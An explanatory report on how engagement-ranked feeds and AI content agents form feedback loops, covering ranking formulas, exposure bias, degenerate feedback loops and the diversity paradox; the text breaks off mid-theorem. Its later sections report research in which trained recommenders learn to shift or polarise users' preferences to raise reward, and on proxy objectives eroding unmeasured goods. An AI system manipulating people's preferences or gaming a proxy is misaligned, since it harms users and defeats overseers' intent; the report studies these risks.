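# How engagement metrics keep feeds and AI agents producing content regardless of its value

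## How an engagement-ranked video feed works

An engagement-ranked feed is a stream of videos or posts that software orders mainly by how strongly it expects each person to react to them. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X all run feeds like this. The software, called a recommender system, also selects the items from a stock far too large for anyone to browse. An engagement metric is a reaction the platform can measure, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or the minutes someone spends watching. Platforms rank items by the reactions they expect, then train the ranking software on the reactions they get. This creates a feedback loop, in which each round of output changes the data used to produce the next.

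### One viewer and one video

When a viewer finishes a six-minute video on fitting a water filter under a kitchen sink, the app has to choose what to show next. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry specialists, divides this process into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, rough search then selects candidates, typically a few hundred, from a stock that can run to billions. A slower model scores each candidate for this viewer at this moment. Finally, the platform adjusts the order, for instance so that one channel doesn't fill the whole screen.

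Suppose the top result is an alarming video about what the water company leaves in the tap water. The viewer opens it, watches four of its nine minutes and writes an angry comment. The platform logs the click, the four minutes and the comment, and engineers later retrain the model on that log along with everyone else's. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Narayanan, says that most large recommenders predict engagement from how similar people reacted to similar posts. After retraining, the model will therefore predict a slightly stronger reaction from viewers like this one to videos like that one. The feed then shows the viewer more water videos, and the platform logs the viewer's reactions to those too.

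Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of the twenty-second clips, leaves over half a million records of their behavior. Still, people engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5 percent on TikTok. The predictions are poor for any single person but much better in aggregate, which Narayanan sees as the source of their power.

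### Engagement in place of value

The platform's logs don't show whether the tap-water video was worth four minutes. That depends on the video's value, which here means how good it is for the viewer or for others when someone judges it on reflection. A company may want advertising revenue, satisfied users or some civic benefit, but as Narayanan explains, it has no good way to trace any of these back to the choice of a single video. It can record clicks and watch time immediately for every video, so it uses engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity that it optimises in place of what it wants.

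Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law: when people use a measure as a target, it stops being a good measure. Before 2012, for example, YouTube optimised for click-through rate, the share of people shown a video who click on it. Clicks had been a fair sign of interest until people began trying to attract them, and clickbait thumbnails, including sexualised images, were soon everywhere on the site. In 2012 the company rebuilt its service around watch time. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the aim was to reduce deceptive clickbait, but critics inside and outside the company later faulted the new measure too. By 2019 YouTube was working on another, "quality watch time", but had not settled how it would work.

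Uploaders adjusted too. YouTube said it had heard from some creators who shortened their videos to raise the share that viewers finished, and from others who lengthened them to collect more minutes. It told both groups that the tactic could backfire because the system was optimising for how much a video added to a longer viewing session, which gave creators a new measure to target.

### YouTube's two-stage design of 2016

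Much of the public understanding of video recommenders goes back to *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), which described two stages, candidate generation and ranking. YouTube has since changed the models in both stages but kept the division between them.

Candidate generation treated recommendation as a classification problem with a separate class for every video. A network used a person's history and context to predict which of several million videos that person would watch next, and kept a few hundred. The ranking network then ordered these by expected watch time per impression, where an impression is one showing of a video to one person. A video that someone saw in the list and ignored counted as zero minutes.

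To predict minutes, the engineers adapted a method for predicting clicks, called weighted logistic regression. del Río (2016), in *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, sets out the weighting: each clicked impression counts in proportion to the time watched, and each unclicked one counts as one. Suppose a video gets N impressions and k clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ. Plain logistic regression would learn the odds of a click, k / (N − k). With the weights, it learns

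odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The true average watch time per impression is the same sum divided by N. Since few people click, N − k is close to N, so the learned odds are close to this average. With 1,000 impressions and 20 clicks that each lead to five minutes of watching, the odds are 100/980, or 0.102, and the true average is 0.100 minutes.

Under this measure, a video that one person in fifty watches for five minutes ties with one that one person in ten watches for one minute. The score doesn't depend on whether viewers were glad they watched.

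### The score and its weights

In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Google engineers Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019) described a later YouTube ranking model with several objectives. Some were engagement objectives, such as clicks and time spent. Others, which they called satisfaction objectives, included likes, dismissals and the ratings people leave on recommendations. They combined these because a person can click on an item and end up not liking it, so no single behaviour shows how useful the item was.

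Several predictions need a rule for combining them. The usual one is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(reaction 1) + w₂ × P(reaction 2) + …

Each P is the model's estimated probability that this viewer will react to this item in a given way, and each w sets how much that reaction counts. X (2026) has published a formula of this form for its "For You" feed. Its model predicts fifteen reactions, including likes, replies, video views and time spent on a post. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them ranks lower.

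The weights decide a great deal. Put the alarming tap-water video against a calm one on how a city treats its water, with invented numbers:

| Predicted reaction | Calm video | Alarming video | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Likes | 0.10 | 0.06 | 2 |
| Comments | 0.01 | 0.05 | c |
| Presses "not interested" | 0.01 | 0.03 | −5 |

The calm video scores 0.65 + 0.01c and the alarming one 0.37 + 0.05c, where c is the weight given to a comment. At a weight of 2, the calm video leads by 0.67 to 0.47. At a weight of 10, the alarming video leads by 0.87 to 0.75. They tie at a weight of 7, where a comment counts as much as three and a half likes. An engineer can therefore reverse the ranking by changing this one weight, even though the videos and the viewer stay the same.

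Real weights have far exceeded that ratio. In the formula that Twitter (now X) published in March 2023, a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, according to a reading of the file relayed by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. One reply was therefore worth 54 likes. Replies are rarer than likes, so part of their larger weight only offsets their lower probability. The figures also soon went out of date. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan noted that Twitter changed the file within days of releasing it and stored the weights apart from the code because it adjusted them so often. He also warned against reading scores as audience sizes. Twitter multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, but their reach could rise by less or more than that, depending on how people reacted to the posts. Facebook's 2018 formula was of the same kind,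 combining likes, reactions, reshares and comments.

Kumthekar and colleagues multiplied the predictions instead of adding them, using weights that engineers tuned by hand for the best result on both engagement and satisfaction. If the weights act as exponents, taking logarithms turns the product back into a weighted sum, and changing the weights can still reverse the order of the two videos. If finishing and liking each have an exponent of 1 and "not interested" is left out, the alarming video ranks higher once the exponent on comments exceeds about 0.46.

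In other systems, a neural network produces the score directly. Moehring and colleagues point out that somebody must still write rules assigning a value to each past like, follow or post before the network can train on them. This moves the judgement about what a comment is worth from the formula into the training labels, where outsiders are even less likely to find it.

### What is public about the systems of 2025 and 2026

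YouTube now finds some of its candidates with a language model. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's Gemini that YouTube adapted and put into production for both long videos and Shorts, its short-form feed. Each video gets a Semantic ID, a short string of codes computed from its content, so that similar videos have similar codes. The model takes in roughly the last hundred videos a person watched, along with other details, and generates the codes of videos the person may want next. A 2025 conference talk on the project, which AI Engineer published, shows a small example of one training exercise, in which the model learns to recover a video hidden from a sequence that somebody watched.

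This design uses engagement data at several points. In the final training stage, the model learns to predict which videos people clicked on. How often each click appears in the training examples depends on a handcrafted reward, which varies with the user and the video. The Semantic IDs also partly reflect behaviour, because the team trained them to be similar for videos that people tend to watch together. The model keeps training on new engagement data, about 250 million examples a day.

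In live tests, He and colleagues added the new model's candidates to the existing pool and, for comparison, gave the same extra room to the best older model. With the new model, views rose by 0.80 percent for long videos and 0.39 percent for Shorts, while a measure they call satisfaction rose by 0.06 and 0.39 percent respectively. YouTube tracks satisfaction separately from views, and the percentages are on different scales, so the smaller satisfaction gain for long videos doesn't show that the extra views were wasted. The new model also drew on a wider range of videos. 95 percent of its impressions were spread across 2.6 times as many different long videos as the older model's, and over 13 times as many Shorts. This counts against the idea that better engagement prediction means showing everyone the same few hits, though it doesn't show how varied any one person's feed is.

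Ranking has moved in a similar direction. *Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that YouTube replaced the individual video identifiers in its homepage ranking model with embeddings built from Semantic IDs. Overall metrics held steady, and click-through rose by 1.11 percent on a seven-day measure that the team treats as a sign of freshness. The gain comes from new uploads. A video that nobody has watched shares the opening codes of its ID with older videos, so the model can apply what it learned from them. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, lists similar uses in ranking at Google, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou. If reactions to old videos set the starting prediction for similar new ones, the feedback loop can give an upload in a previously rewarded format an advantage before anyone has watched it.

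YouTube uses viewers' explicit feedback as well as their behaviour. The software vendor OutlierKit quotes YouTube's help pages, which list satisfaction surveys, likes, dislikes and "not interested" presses among the main signals. According to OutlierKit, YouTube has never published how much each signal counts. A YouTube briefing of September 2026, as summarised in OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most* (2026), said only that no single metric is decisive and that the weighting varies by person and device.

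TikTok has disclosed less. Moehring and colleagues say its two key metrics are retention (whether people come back) and time spent. Narayanan adds that watching a clip to the end appears to be a strong signal, which may help explain why videos under fifteen seconds kept dominating the app after it lifted its length limit.

X has published the most code. It released a new version on 20 January 2026, as the trade site PPC Land reported, and in May added a small trained model that outsiders can run. Outsiders can confirm that X computes a weighted sum, but the release still omits the values of the weights, so they can't work out whether the calm video or the alarming one would rank higher.

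### What the log leaves out

All of these models learn from a record with a large gap, because the platform has reactions only to the videos it showed. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) distinguishes several distortions that result. Exposure bias arises because a missing reaction may mean either that the person wasn't interested or that they were never shown the video. Selection bias arises because people choose what to respond to, and position bias arises because items near the top draw attention regardless of merit.

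The log gives E[reaction | shown], the average reaction among videos the system showed. To choose well, the platform needs the average reaction it would get if it showed a given video, including one it has been holding back. The two averages agree when the decision to show a video does not depend on the reaction the platform expects. An engagement-ranked feed chooses videos based on that expected reaction, so the two can differ.

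Suppose the model correctly estimates a 30 percent chance that our viewer will finish a water-scare video, but puts the chance for a pottery video at 20 percent when it is really 45. With one slot to fill, the feed shows the water video every time. The viewer finishes it about 30 percent of the time, so an engineer who checks the model against the log finds it accurate. The mistake about pottery goes undetected because the feed never shows the pottery video and so collects no data on it.

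Kumthekar and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained on data from the current system inherits that system's bias, and said that how to reduce it was an open question. They dealt with the bias from a video's position. A small side network received facts such as its place in the list and estimated how much of the reaction that place explained, and the main network learned the rest. This helps to separate good videos from well-placed ones among those on the screen, but it can't supply a reaction to the pottery video, which wasn't shown. The 2016 system partly addressed this. The reading notes *Covington 2016* explain that its engineers trained it on all YouTube watches, not only those that came from recommendations. If the viewer searched for pottery and watched a video, the model could learn from that.

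Exploration goes further by deliberately showing some items the platform is unsure about to learn how people react, even though many of them will flop. Narayanan singles out TikTok for its emphasis on this. In the example, repeatedly showing pottery videos to this viewer and similar viewers would move the estimate from 20 percent toward the true 45. Exploration improves the platform's knowledge of what people will watch, but even a log without any exposure bias would contain only reactions. Mathematical models can describe how estimation errors build up over many rounds.

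### Autoplay and infinite scroll

Without autoplay, a session ends when a video finishes unless the viewer chooses another. Autoplay starts the next video by itself, so the session continues until the viewer stops it. On YouTube, the next autoplay video comes from the ranked list of suggested videos, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal, so the recommender determines what plays next.

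Infinite scroll removes another stopping point, the end of the page. In a paged list, the reader has to press a button after the last item to see more. With infinite scroll, the app loads more items before the reader reaches the bottom. Short-video apps combine infinite scroll with autoplay, so one swipe brings up the next clip already playing.

Both features can also affect the log. Moehring and colleagues class watch time as an ambiguous signal because people spend time on things for many reasons. With autoplay, watch time can also accumulate simply because nobody stopped the video. If our viewer falls asleep during the water videos, the platform keeps recording watch time, which looks like interest unless the platform discounts it. This doesn't show how much extra viewing the features cause, since some people would have picked another video anyway, and for them the features only remove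 a pause.

### What makes the loop self-perpetuating

In this report, a self-perpetuating system is one that keeps producing output because past output earned a reward, and that has no step for deciding whether to stop.

In the code that X published, a first set of filters removes duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts with blocked authors or muted words. The system then sorts the remaining posts by score and takes the top K, and a final set of filters removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. None of the listed filters drops a post because its score is too low. Posts are only ranked against each other, so the best of a poor batch still comes first, and a viewer who has had enough water videos gets the least bad of the remaining candidates. Pressing "not interested" changes what comes next but doesn't stop the feed. Continuous training of production models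 also has no set final step, which is partly why He and colleagues chose one of their settings.

The cycle has no stopping rule, meaning a condition, budget or limit that ends or pauses the output, and it can continue without any intent on the software's part. In practice, sessions end when the viewer closes the app, but this check is outside the system, and autoplay and infinite scroll make it harder to use. A business that depends on advertising has little reason to add a check of its own. Moehring and colleagues describe how longer use brings in both revenue and data for better ad targeting, which strengthens the incentive to seek longer use.

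The loop comes in three versions, which differ in who makes the content. In the simplest version, the system only selects from videos that people made for their own reasons, so it can repeat a theme only until it runs out of videos on that theme.

In another version, people or generative models make content to suit the ranking. De Pasquale and colleagues treat viewers, the recommender and creators as one coupled system, in which each has an internal state that changes in response to what the recommender shows. Creators learn which formats get engagement and shift toward them, often choosing emotional or sensational ones. The tap-water video may exist because an earlier one did well. Because rewards now influence which videos get made, the feed no longer runs out of videos on a rewarded theme.

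An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as give answers. It can write a post or generate a video, publish it, read the view count and decide what to make next, with no person involved between rounds. Human creators get tired, lose interest or run out of money, but an agent may have no such limits unless its operator sets them.

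## Why repeated recommendation narrows a feed

In the pottery example, the user's taste stayed the same, but the feed's prediction of it was wrong. Exposure can also change tastes. If each alarming water video makes the next one a little more appealing, the feed can narrow even when all its predictions are right.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, modelled this process by separating two effects that are often confused. They use "echo chamber" to mean that repeated exposure strengthens or weakens someone's interest in an item, and "filter bubble" to mean only that a recommender shows people a limited selection. They could then ask first how a person's interest in an item changes as it keeps appearing, and then what difference the recommender makes.

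### How watching changes interest

In the model, the viewer has an interest score, m, for each item, which can be one video or a whole category, such as water scares. The score is positive if the viewer is interested and negative if not. In the version the team simulated, the probability of a click is the sigmoid of the score, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), so a score of 0 gives 50 percent and a score of 2 gives 88 percent. Interest typically rises after a click and falls when the viewer sees the item and ignores it.

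The simplest version leaves out chance and makes the change in interest depend on its current level:

m(t+1) = (1 + k) × m(t) + b

Here k sets how strongly current interest adds to later interest, and b is a constant drift. If b is 0, the viewer starts with an interest of 0.2 in each of three categories, and the feed shows all three at every step, then interest in each category after t steps is 0.2 × (1 + k)ᵗ.

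| Category | k | Interest after 50 steps | Click probability at start | Click probability after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water scares | 0.05 | 2.29 | 55% | 91% |
| Home repairs | 0.02 | 0.54 | 55% | 63% |
| Cookery | −0.05 | 0.02 | 55% | 50% |

A feed with one slot would now show water scares every time, since they are the most likely to get a click, even though the viewer started with no preference among the three categories.

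The sign of k matters most. When k is positive, interest moves exponentially away from a balance point, −b/k. That point is 0 in this example, so a viewer who started at −0.2 on water scares would end at −2.29, with a click probability of 9 percent. When k is between −2 and 0, as for someone who gets tired of a subject, interest returns to the balance point however often the feed shows the category. Jiang and colleagues didn't estimate k for real viewers. They note that nobody can observe interest directly, so a study of real people would need a good proxy for it.

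### Weak and strong degeneracy

The team defined extreme change using the distance between the viewer's current and initial interests, calculated as the square root of the summed squared changes across all items. Interest is weakly degenerate if this distance grows without bound, even if it sometimes falls back (its limsup is infinite). It is strongly degenerate if the distance eventually stays above any given bound (its limit is infinite). Both definitions require this to happen with probability 1.

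Two theorems give conditions for an item that the feed shows again and again, when chance affects each change in interest. Let F(m, 0) be the probability that interest fails to rise on the next step, given that it now stands at m. Weak degeneracy follows if F is continuous at a step of zero and some threshold m* exists such that:

- F(m, 0) < 1 whenever m ≥ m*, so interest above the threshold always has some chance of rising
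- F(m, 0) > 0 whenever m ≤ m*, so interest below the threshold always has some chance of falling

The proof shows that a long enough run of steps in one direction would carry the viewer out of any bounded range of interest. Such a run may be unlikely, but its probability never drops below some fixed positive number, so with unlimited attempts it is certain to happen.

These conditions are very mild and can hold even for a viewer who tires of things, as long as chance can still move their interest either way. But chance might take longer than a lifetime to push this viewer's interest past a high bound, so we can conclude little about real feeds from weak degeneracy alone.

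Strong degeneracy needs two more conditions. No step can be larger than some constant c, and for some ε > 0, the average step must be above ε when m is large enough and below −ε when m is negative enough. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity. Far from the middle, the steady push outweighs the chance steps, so more than half the time interest never comes back. If it does come back, it eventually leaves again with the same odds, so it can't keep returning forever.

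When these conditions hold, a platform can prevent degeneracy only by limiting how many times it shows each item. With a fixed stock of items, this is impossible in the long run, because an endless feed must repeat at least one item without limit. The platform can then control only how fast interest drifts.

### Five recommenders compared

Jiang and colleagues then simulated one viewer and 100 items, with five items on screen at each of 5,000 steps. Each item had its own step size, δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. A click changed the viewer's interest in an item by δ, and a missed click changed it by −δ. The average change is therefore δ × (2p − 1), where p is the probability of a click. This is about a tenth of δ at an interest of 0.2 and about four fifths of δ at 2.29. When δ is positive, the drift therefore speeds up as interest grows.

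The team ran five recommenders 30 times each and measured how far the viewer's interests had moved per step. From fastest to slowest, they were:

| Recommender | How it chose the five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Took the items with the largest δ |
| Oracle | Knew the viewer's exact interests and took the highest |
| Thompson sampling | Drew a plausible click rate for each item from its record and took the highest draws |
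| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Showed untried items first, then added a bonus to the click rates of items it had rarely shown |
| Random | Picked items at random |

Under every recommender except Random, the items on screen and the viewer's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. This happened by far the fastest under the Optimal Oracle.

Accuracy speeds up narrowing because the Oracle always shows what the viewer already likes best. Those items get clicks, the clicks raise interest, and the same items stay on top. A less accurate recommender gives some slots to other items, which usually slows narrowing. But when the team added a small random error to the Oracle's scores, narrowing got faster. The error occasionally brought up an item with a larger δ than the current top five, and that item then displaced one of them. Only larger errors slowed narrowing. Exploration can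 therefore speed up narrowing if the recommender uses it to find the items that raise the viewer's interest fastest.

The team says that interest in every item in this simulation eventually becomes extreme, but this can't be right for items with a negative δ, about half of the total. A click on one of these items lowers interest and a missed click raises it, so the average push moves interest back toward zero and the condition for strong degeneracy fails. The narrowing doesn't depend on the team's claim, because the items with a positive δ cause it.

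A larger stock of items slowed narrowing under the three recommenders that explore, but sped it up under both oracles, which had more fast-moving items to choose from. With 10,000 items, UCB spent so long on untried ones that narrowing did not get going within 5,000 steps, though it would have eventually. The team also tried adding items during the run. Letting the total added grow with the square root of elapsed time was enough to stop the drift under Random and nearly enough to flatten it under UCB. Thompson sampling needed five new items at every step. Both oracles narrowed the feed regardless, so new items help only if the recommender shows them.

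YouTube and TikTok receive new videos all the time, but if an item is a category of video, a thousand new water-scare videos add nothing to the stock of items, so they don't meet this condition.

Exploration has drawbacks for viewers too. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each person has a limit beyond which more unfamiliar items stop helping, so a platform that adds novelty until its overall metrics fall will overlook people who have already passed their limit.

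### The incentive to change the viewer

In these simulations, the change in taste is a side effect of showing items that get clicks. The change can also raise a recommender's score, because a viewer who clicks on 91 percent of water scares is easier to predict than one who clicks on 55 percent.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behavior. A news recommender could cause such a shift by driving away readers who are hard to predict, or by changing what its remaining readers want. These shifts aren't always harmful. An effective collision alarm also changes the data it receives, because drivers crash less often.

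The paper defines an incentive as present when some behavior would improve the system's measured performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method wouldn't teach the system that behavior even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. A system pursues the incentive only if it behaves that way, which may not happen if the behavior is too hard to learn.

To find out which training methods reveal an incentive, the researchers built a small game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. Always cooperating earns 0 points a round, and always defecting earns −0.5. The researchers set the program to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should always defect.

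Programs that learned through simple gradient updates almost always defected. The team then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although the reward hadn't changed. Copies that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the selection step compared them, so they spread. Q-learning, a different method, also led to cooperation 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, without population-based training. In those runs, the program's estimates failed to separate the value of a move from the value of the move before it.

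Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article always raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made predictions more accurate than ordinary training did, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more change only at accuracies above 60 percent. The simulation's rules guaranteed some change, so the finding is about how much change the training method added.

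As a remedy, the team rotated programs among several copies of the environment, so that no program stayed to benefit from changes it had caused. This brought cooperation in the game down to nearly its original level but did not work well in the news simulation.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise reward over a whole series of recommendations. This training directly rewards recommendations that get fewer clicks now if they lead to more clicks later. They call user tampering "learnable" if changing a person's preferences would raise the system's expected reward. A system "exploits" it if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

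Their simulation had 30 recommendations per session, three news sources (left, centre and right) and five kinds of user. Drawing on studies of polarisation on social media, they assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more likely to click on posts from their own side. One user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance for the other two sources.

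Showing this user 30 left-wing posts would yield 12 clicks on average if the user's chance of clicking stayed the same. If the system instead showed eight right-wing posts and then 22 left-wing ones, the right-wing posts would yield 0.8 clicks on average. This sequence would get more clicks in total if it raised the chance of a click on each later left-wing post above about 51 percent. The simulation allowed that chance to rise to 75 percent.

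The Q-learning system learned a strategy of this kind. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their leanings, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing posts, and the rest showing mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and showed centrist posts to centrists, whom it could not polarise. The pattern also appeared with users it had not encountered in training.

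A much simpler policy earned a similar reward. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best. Repeated training still converged on tampering, even though a good score didn't require it.

### What deployed systems optimise

Neither team tested a deployed recommender, and published accounts differ on how widely platforms use reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that Facebook and other major platforms had begun to use it. Three years later, De Pasquale and colleagues described it as promising but largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. One practical reason, according to *RecoMind* (2025), is that moving an existing recommender to reinforcement learning is costly and risky. The paper also notes that the usual alternative, predicting only the immediate reaction, can produce repetitive and narrow content. A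 feed can therefore narrow even when the system has no incentive to change its users.

Companies can also reward long-term results without switching to reinforcement learning. Pinterest trains its recommenders to predict "downstream rewards", which include engaging more deeply later in a session and adopting uses beyond one's established interests. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that using these rewards raised engagement and retention in live tests. The reward for new uses should work against narrowing. But higher retention doesn't show whether a recommender found what people already wanted or changed what they wanted.

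That question is hard to settle even with a platform's own data. Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploitation by comparing a real system with one trained in a world where recommendations don't change preferences. Researchers can simulate such a world, but they can't create it in a live test, because the control group also watches recommended videos. The simulations show that an incentive to change preferences can exist and that standard training methods can produce systems that act on it, but not that any particular feed does so.

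### Limited interest, linked topics and other people

Jiang and colleagues' model allows interest to grow without limit, which no person's interest can do. This assumption matters less than it seems because they show that their theorems also cover a bounded scale, if "extreme" means approaching either end of the scale.

In an example from De Pasquale and colleagues, viewers and content each have a position on a scale from 0 to 1. The recommender shows content at 1 to viewers above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. Each showing moves the viewer a fraction α of the way toward the content. With α at 0.1, viewers who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach about 0.95 and 0.05 after 20 steps, so the gap between them grows from 0.1 to about 0.9.

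De Pasquale and colleagues then replaced a share ε of the recommendations with content drawn at random from the whole scale. This stops people's interests from moving steadily to the ends of the scale, but a modest random share still leaves people far apart. With ε at 0.2, the average recommendation for someone above 0.5 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so their interest settles near 0.9. In simulations of 100 users, a larger random share reduced both polarisation and engagement. The loss of engagement follows partly from the assumption that people engage most with content they agree with. They note that people also engage with things that offend them.

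Viewers may also resist this narrowing. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who consider both the recommendation and their current opinion when they respond. Someone who skips an interesting water video to keep such videos from filling the feed weakens the link between interest and clicks that the simpler model depends on.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge two other assumptions made for simplicity, that items don't affect each other and that users don't affect each other. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) drops both. In its model, a person's opinion on a topic responds to neighbours, related topics, the person's own inner beliefs and recommendations. The platform chooses recommendations to get the best total score, which rewards agreement between recommendations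 and opinions as a stand-in for engagement. The score penalizes extreme opinions, movement away from where opinions would otherwise have settled, and heavy use of recommendations.

If every person and topic has the same weights, and one further penalty on recommendations far from a person's current view is left out, their condition for a well-behaved design reduces to

w(extremes) + w(movement) > w(engagement)² / (4 × w(heavy use))

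With all three penalty weights at 1, the engagement weight has to stay below about 2.8. Because the engagement weight is squared, doubling it requires the penalties on extremes and movement together to be four times as large. If the engagement weight is too large for the penalties, the policy with the best score can let opinions grow without limit. In other cases, no policy reaches the best possible score.

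Jiang and colleagues concluded that runaway interest comes from the viewer, and that a recommender can only speed it up or slow it down. In Mariano and Frasca's model, the recommender can be the cause, because opinions settle by themselves but can become unstable when its objective overvalues engagement. Their result assumes that the platform knows everyone's opinions and how people influence one another, which no real platform does.

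Recommendations can have unexpected outcomes even without personalisation. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) models people whose response to a recommendation depends on their prior beliefs, in line with confirmation bias. The system could have two different stable outcomes even when everyone received the same recommendation.

### More variety for each person, less across the population

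A feed can become more varied for each person while the population's choices become more alike, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose ten people each watch only one subject, and each subject is different. A recommender then leads all ten to divide their time among the same three popular subjects. Each person now watches three subjects instead of one, but the group as a whole watches three instead of ten.

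*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found the pattern in simulated purchases. As people relied more on recommendations, each person's purchases became 11 to 35 percent less concentrated, depending on the recommender. Diversity across the population fell by as much as 28 percent, and average similarity between users rose by up to 110 percent.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) tested whether this pattern holds over time. They started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories, then simulated two years of choices with eight recommenders, retraining them as new data came in. An adoption rate set how often simulated users chose from the recommendations rather than on their own. The team measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when choices are spread evenly across items and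 approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all of them.

At the end of the runs, individual choices were generally more varied when adoption was higher, strongly so on Last.fm but only mildly on Amazon. But choices across the Amazon population became more concentrated. The results depended considerably on the algorithm. With SpectralCF, the population's Gini coefficient was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption, while ItemKNN sent more attention to less popular items.

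When the team followed each run month by month, individual diversity fell at every adoption rate. Heavier users of recommendations still looked more diverse at the end because they had started out more diverse. *Social Physics* (2026), published later in the year, still describes the older version of the paradox and does not mention this decline.

The individual measure can mislead because it covers only items a person has already chosen. Someone who listens to two artists equally gets a perfect score of 0, while someone who listens unevenly to fifty gets a worse one. Barlacchi and colleagues found that SpectralCF's apparent gain on Last.fm came from people dividing their listening differently among familiar artists, with no real exploration.

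Concentration across the population also grew more slowly over time and began to level off, whereas the drift in the 2019 model was endless. More importantly, the adoption rates included zero, at which the simulated people ignored recommendations altogether. When choosing for themselves, they drew 40 percent of their options from their own past favorites and another 40 percent from generally popular items. Repetition was built into their behavior, so the recommender can't account for all of the decline over time.

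*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) simulates recommendations for city venues and compares each algorithm with a control copy that is trained only once. If 40 percent of venues ended up without visitors under retraining and 30 percent without it, retraining would account for 10 of those 40 percentage points, or a quarter of the loss. The same comparison for a video feed would measure what retraining on viewers' reactions adds, though the frozen copy would still influence what people watch.

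## When engagement rises and value falls

A platform can increase engagement while people get less of what they value. This can happen because the platform's objective leaves out things that matter, or because viewers keep watching when they would rather stop. A narrow feed isn't always bad, since someone who loves pottery may be happy to watch nothing else.

### An objective that leaves things out

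*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. The person is better off whenever any feature increases and the rest stay the same. But resources are limited, so past a certain point one feature can increase only if another decreases. The machine changes the world step by step, raising its objective toward the highest level the limits allow.

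The paper's example is a content feed whose total value is the sum of four goods: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents people's limited attention and the limited screen space. Because revenue is easy to measure while well-being is extremely hard to, the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

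The feed starts in chronological or random order, with plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose the machine then raises the two goods in the proxy by equal amounts and pays for this by lowering the other two equally:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
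| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total value rises at first because revenue and engagement quality are scarce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a good as the value that a little more of it adds, divided by the resources it uses up. In this example, the sensitivity of a good at level s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so resources moved from diversity to revenue produce seven times as much value as before. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the sensitivities are equal, and moving more resources in the same direction reduces total value. A company that tracked only the proxy would see it rise from 2 to 10 and then to 14.1, and couldn't tell from it that total value had started to fall after 10.

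The paper's first theorem is that if the process settles at some state, every good missing from the proxy has fallen to its minimum. If any diversity remained, the machine could reduce it slightly, put the freed resources into revenue and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

The total can rise even when one good falls to its minimum. If the proxy had included three of the four goods, the process would have ended with each of those at 5.77 and the fourth at 0, for a total of 17.3, up from 16 at the start.

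A further theorem gives the conditions under which an incomplete objective becomes as costly as one likes. Pick any level of total value, u, however low. Optimising the proxy indefinitely is certain to bring total value down to u or below if:

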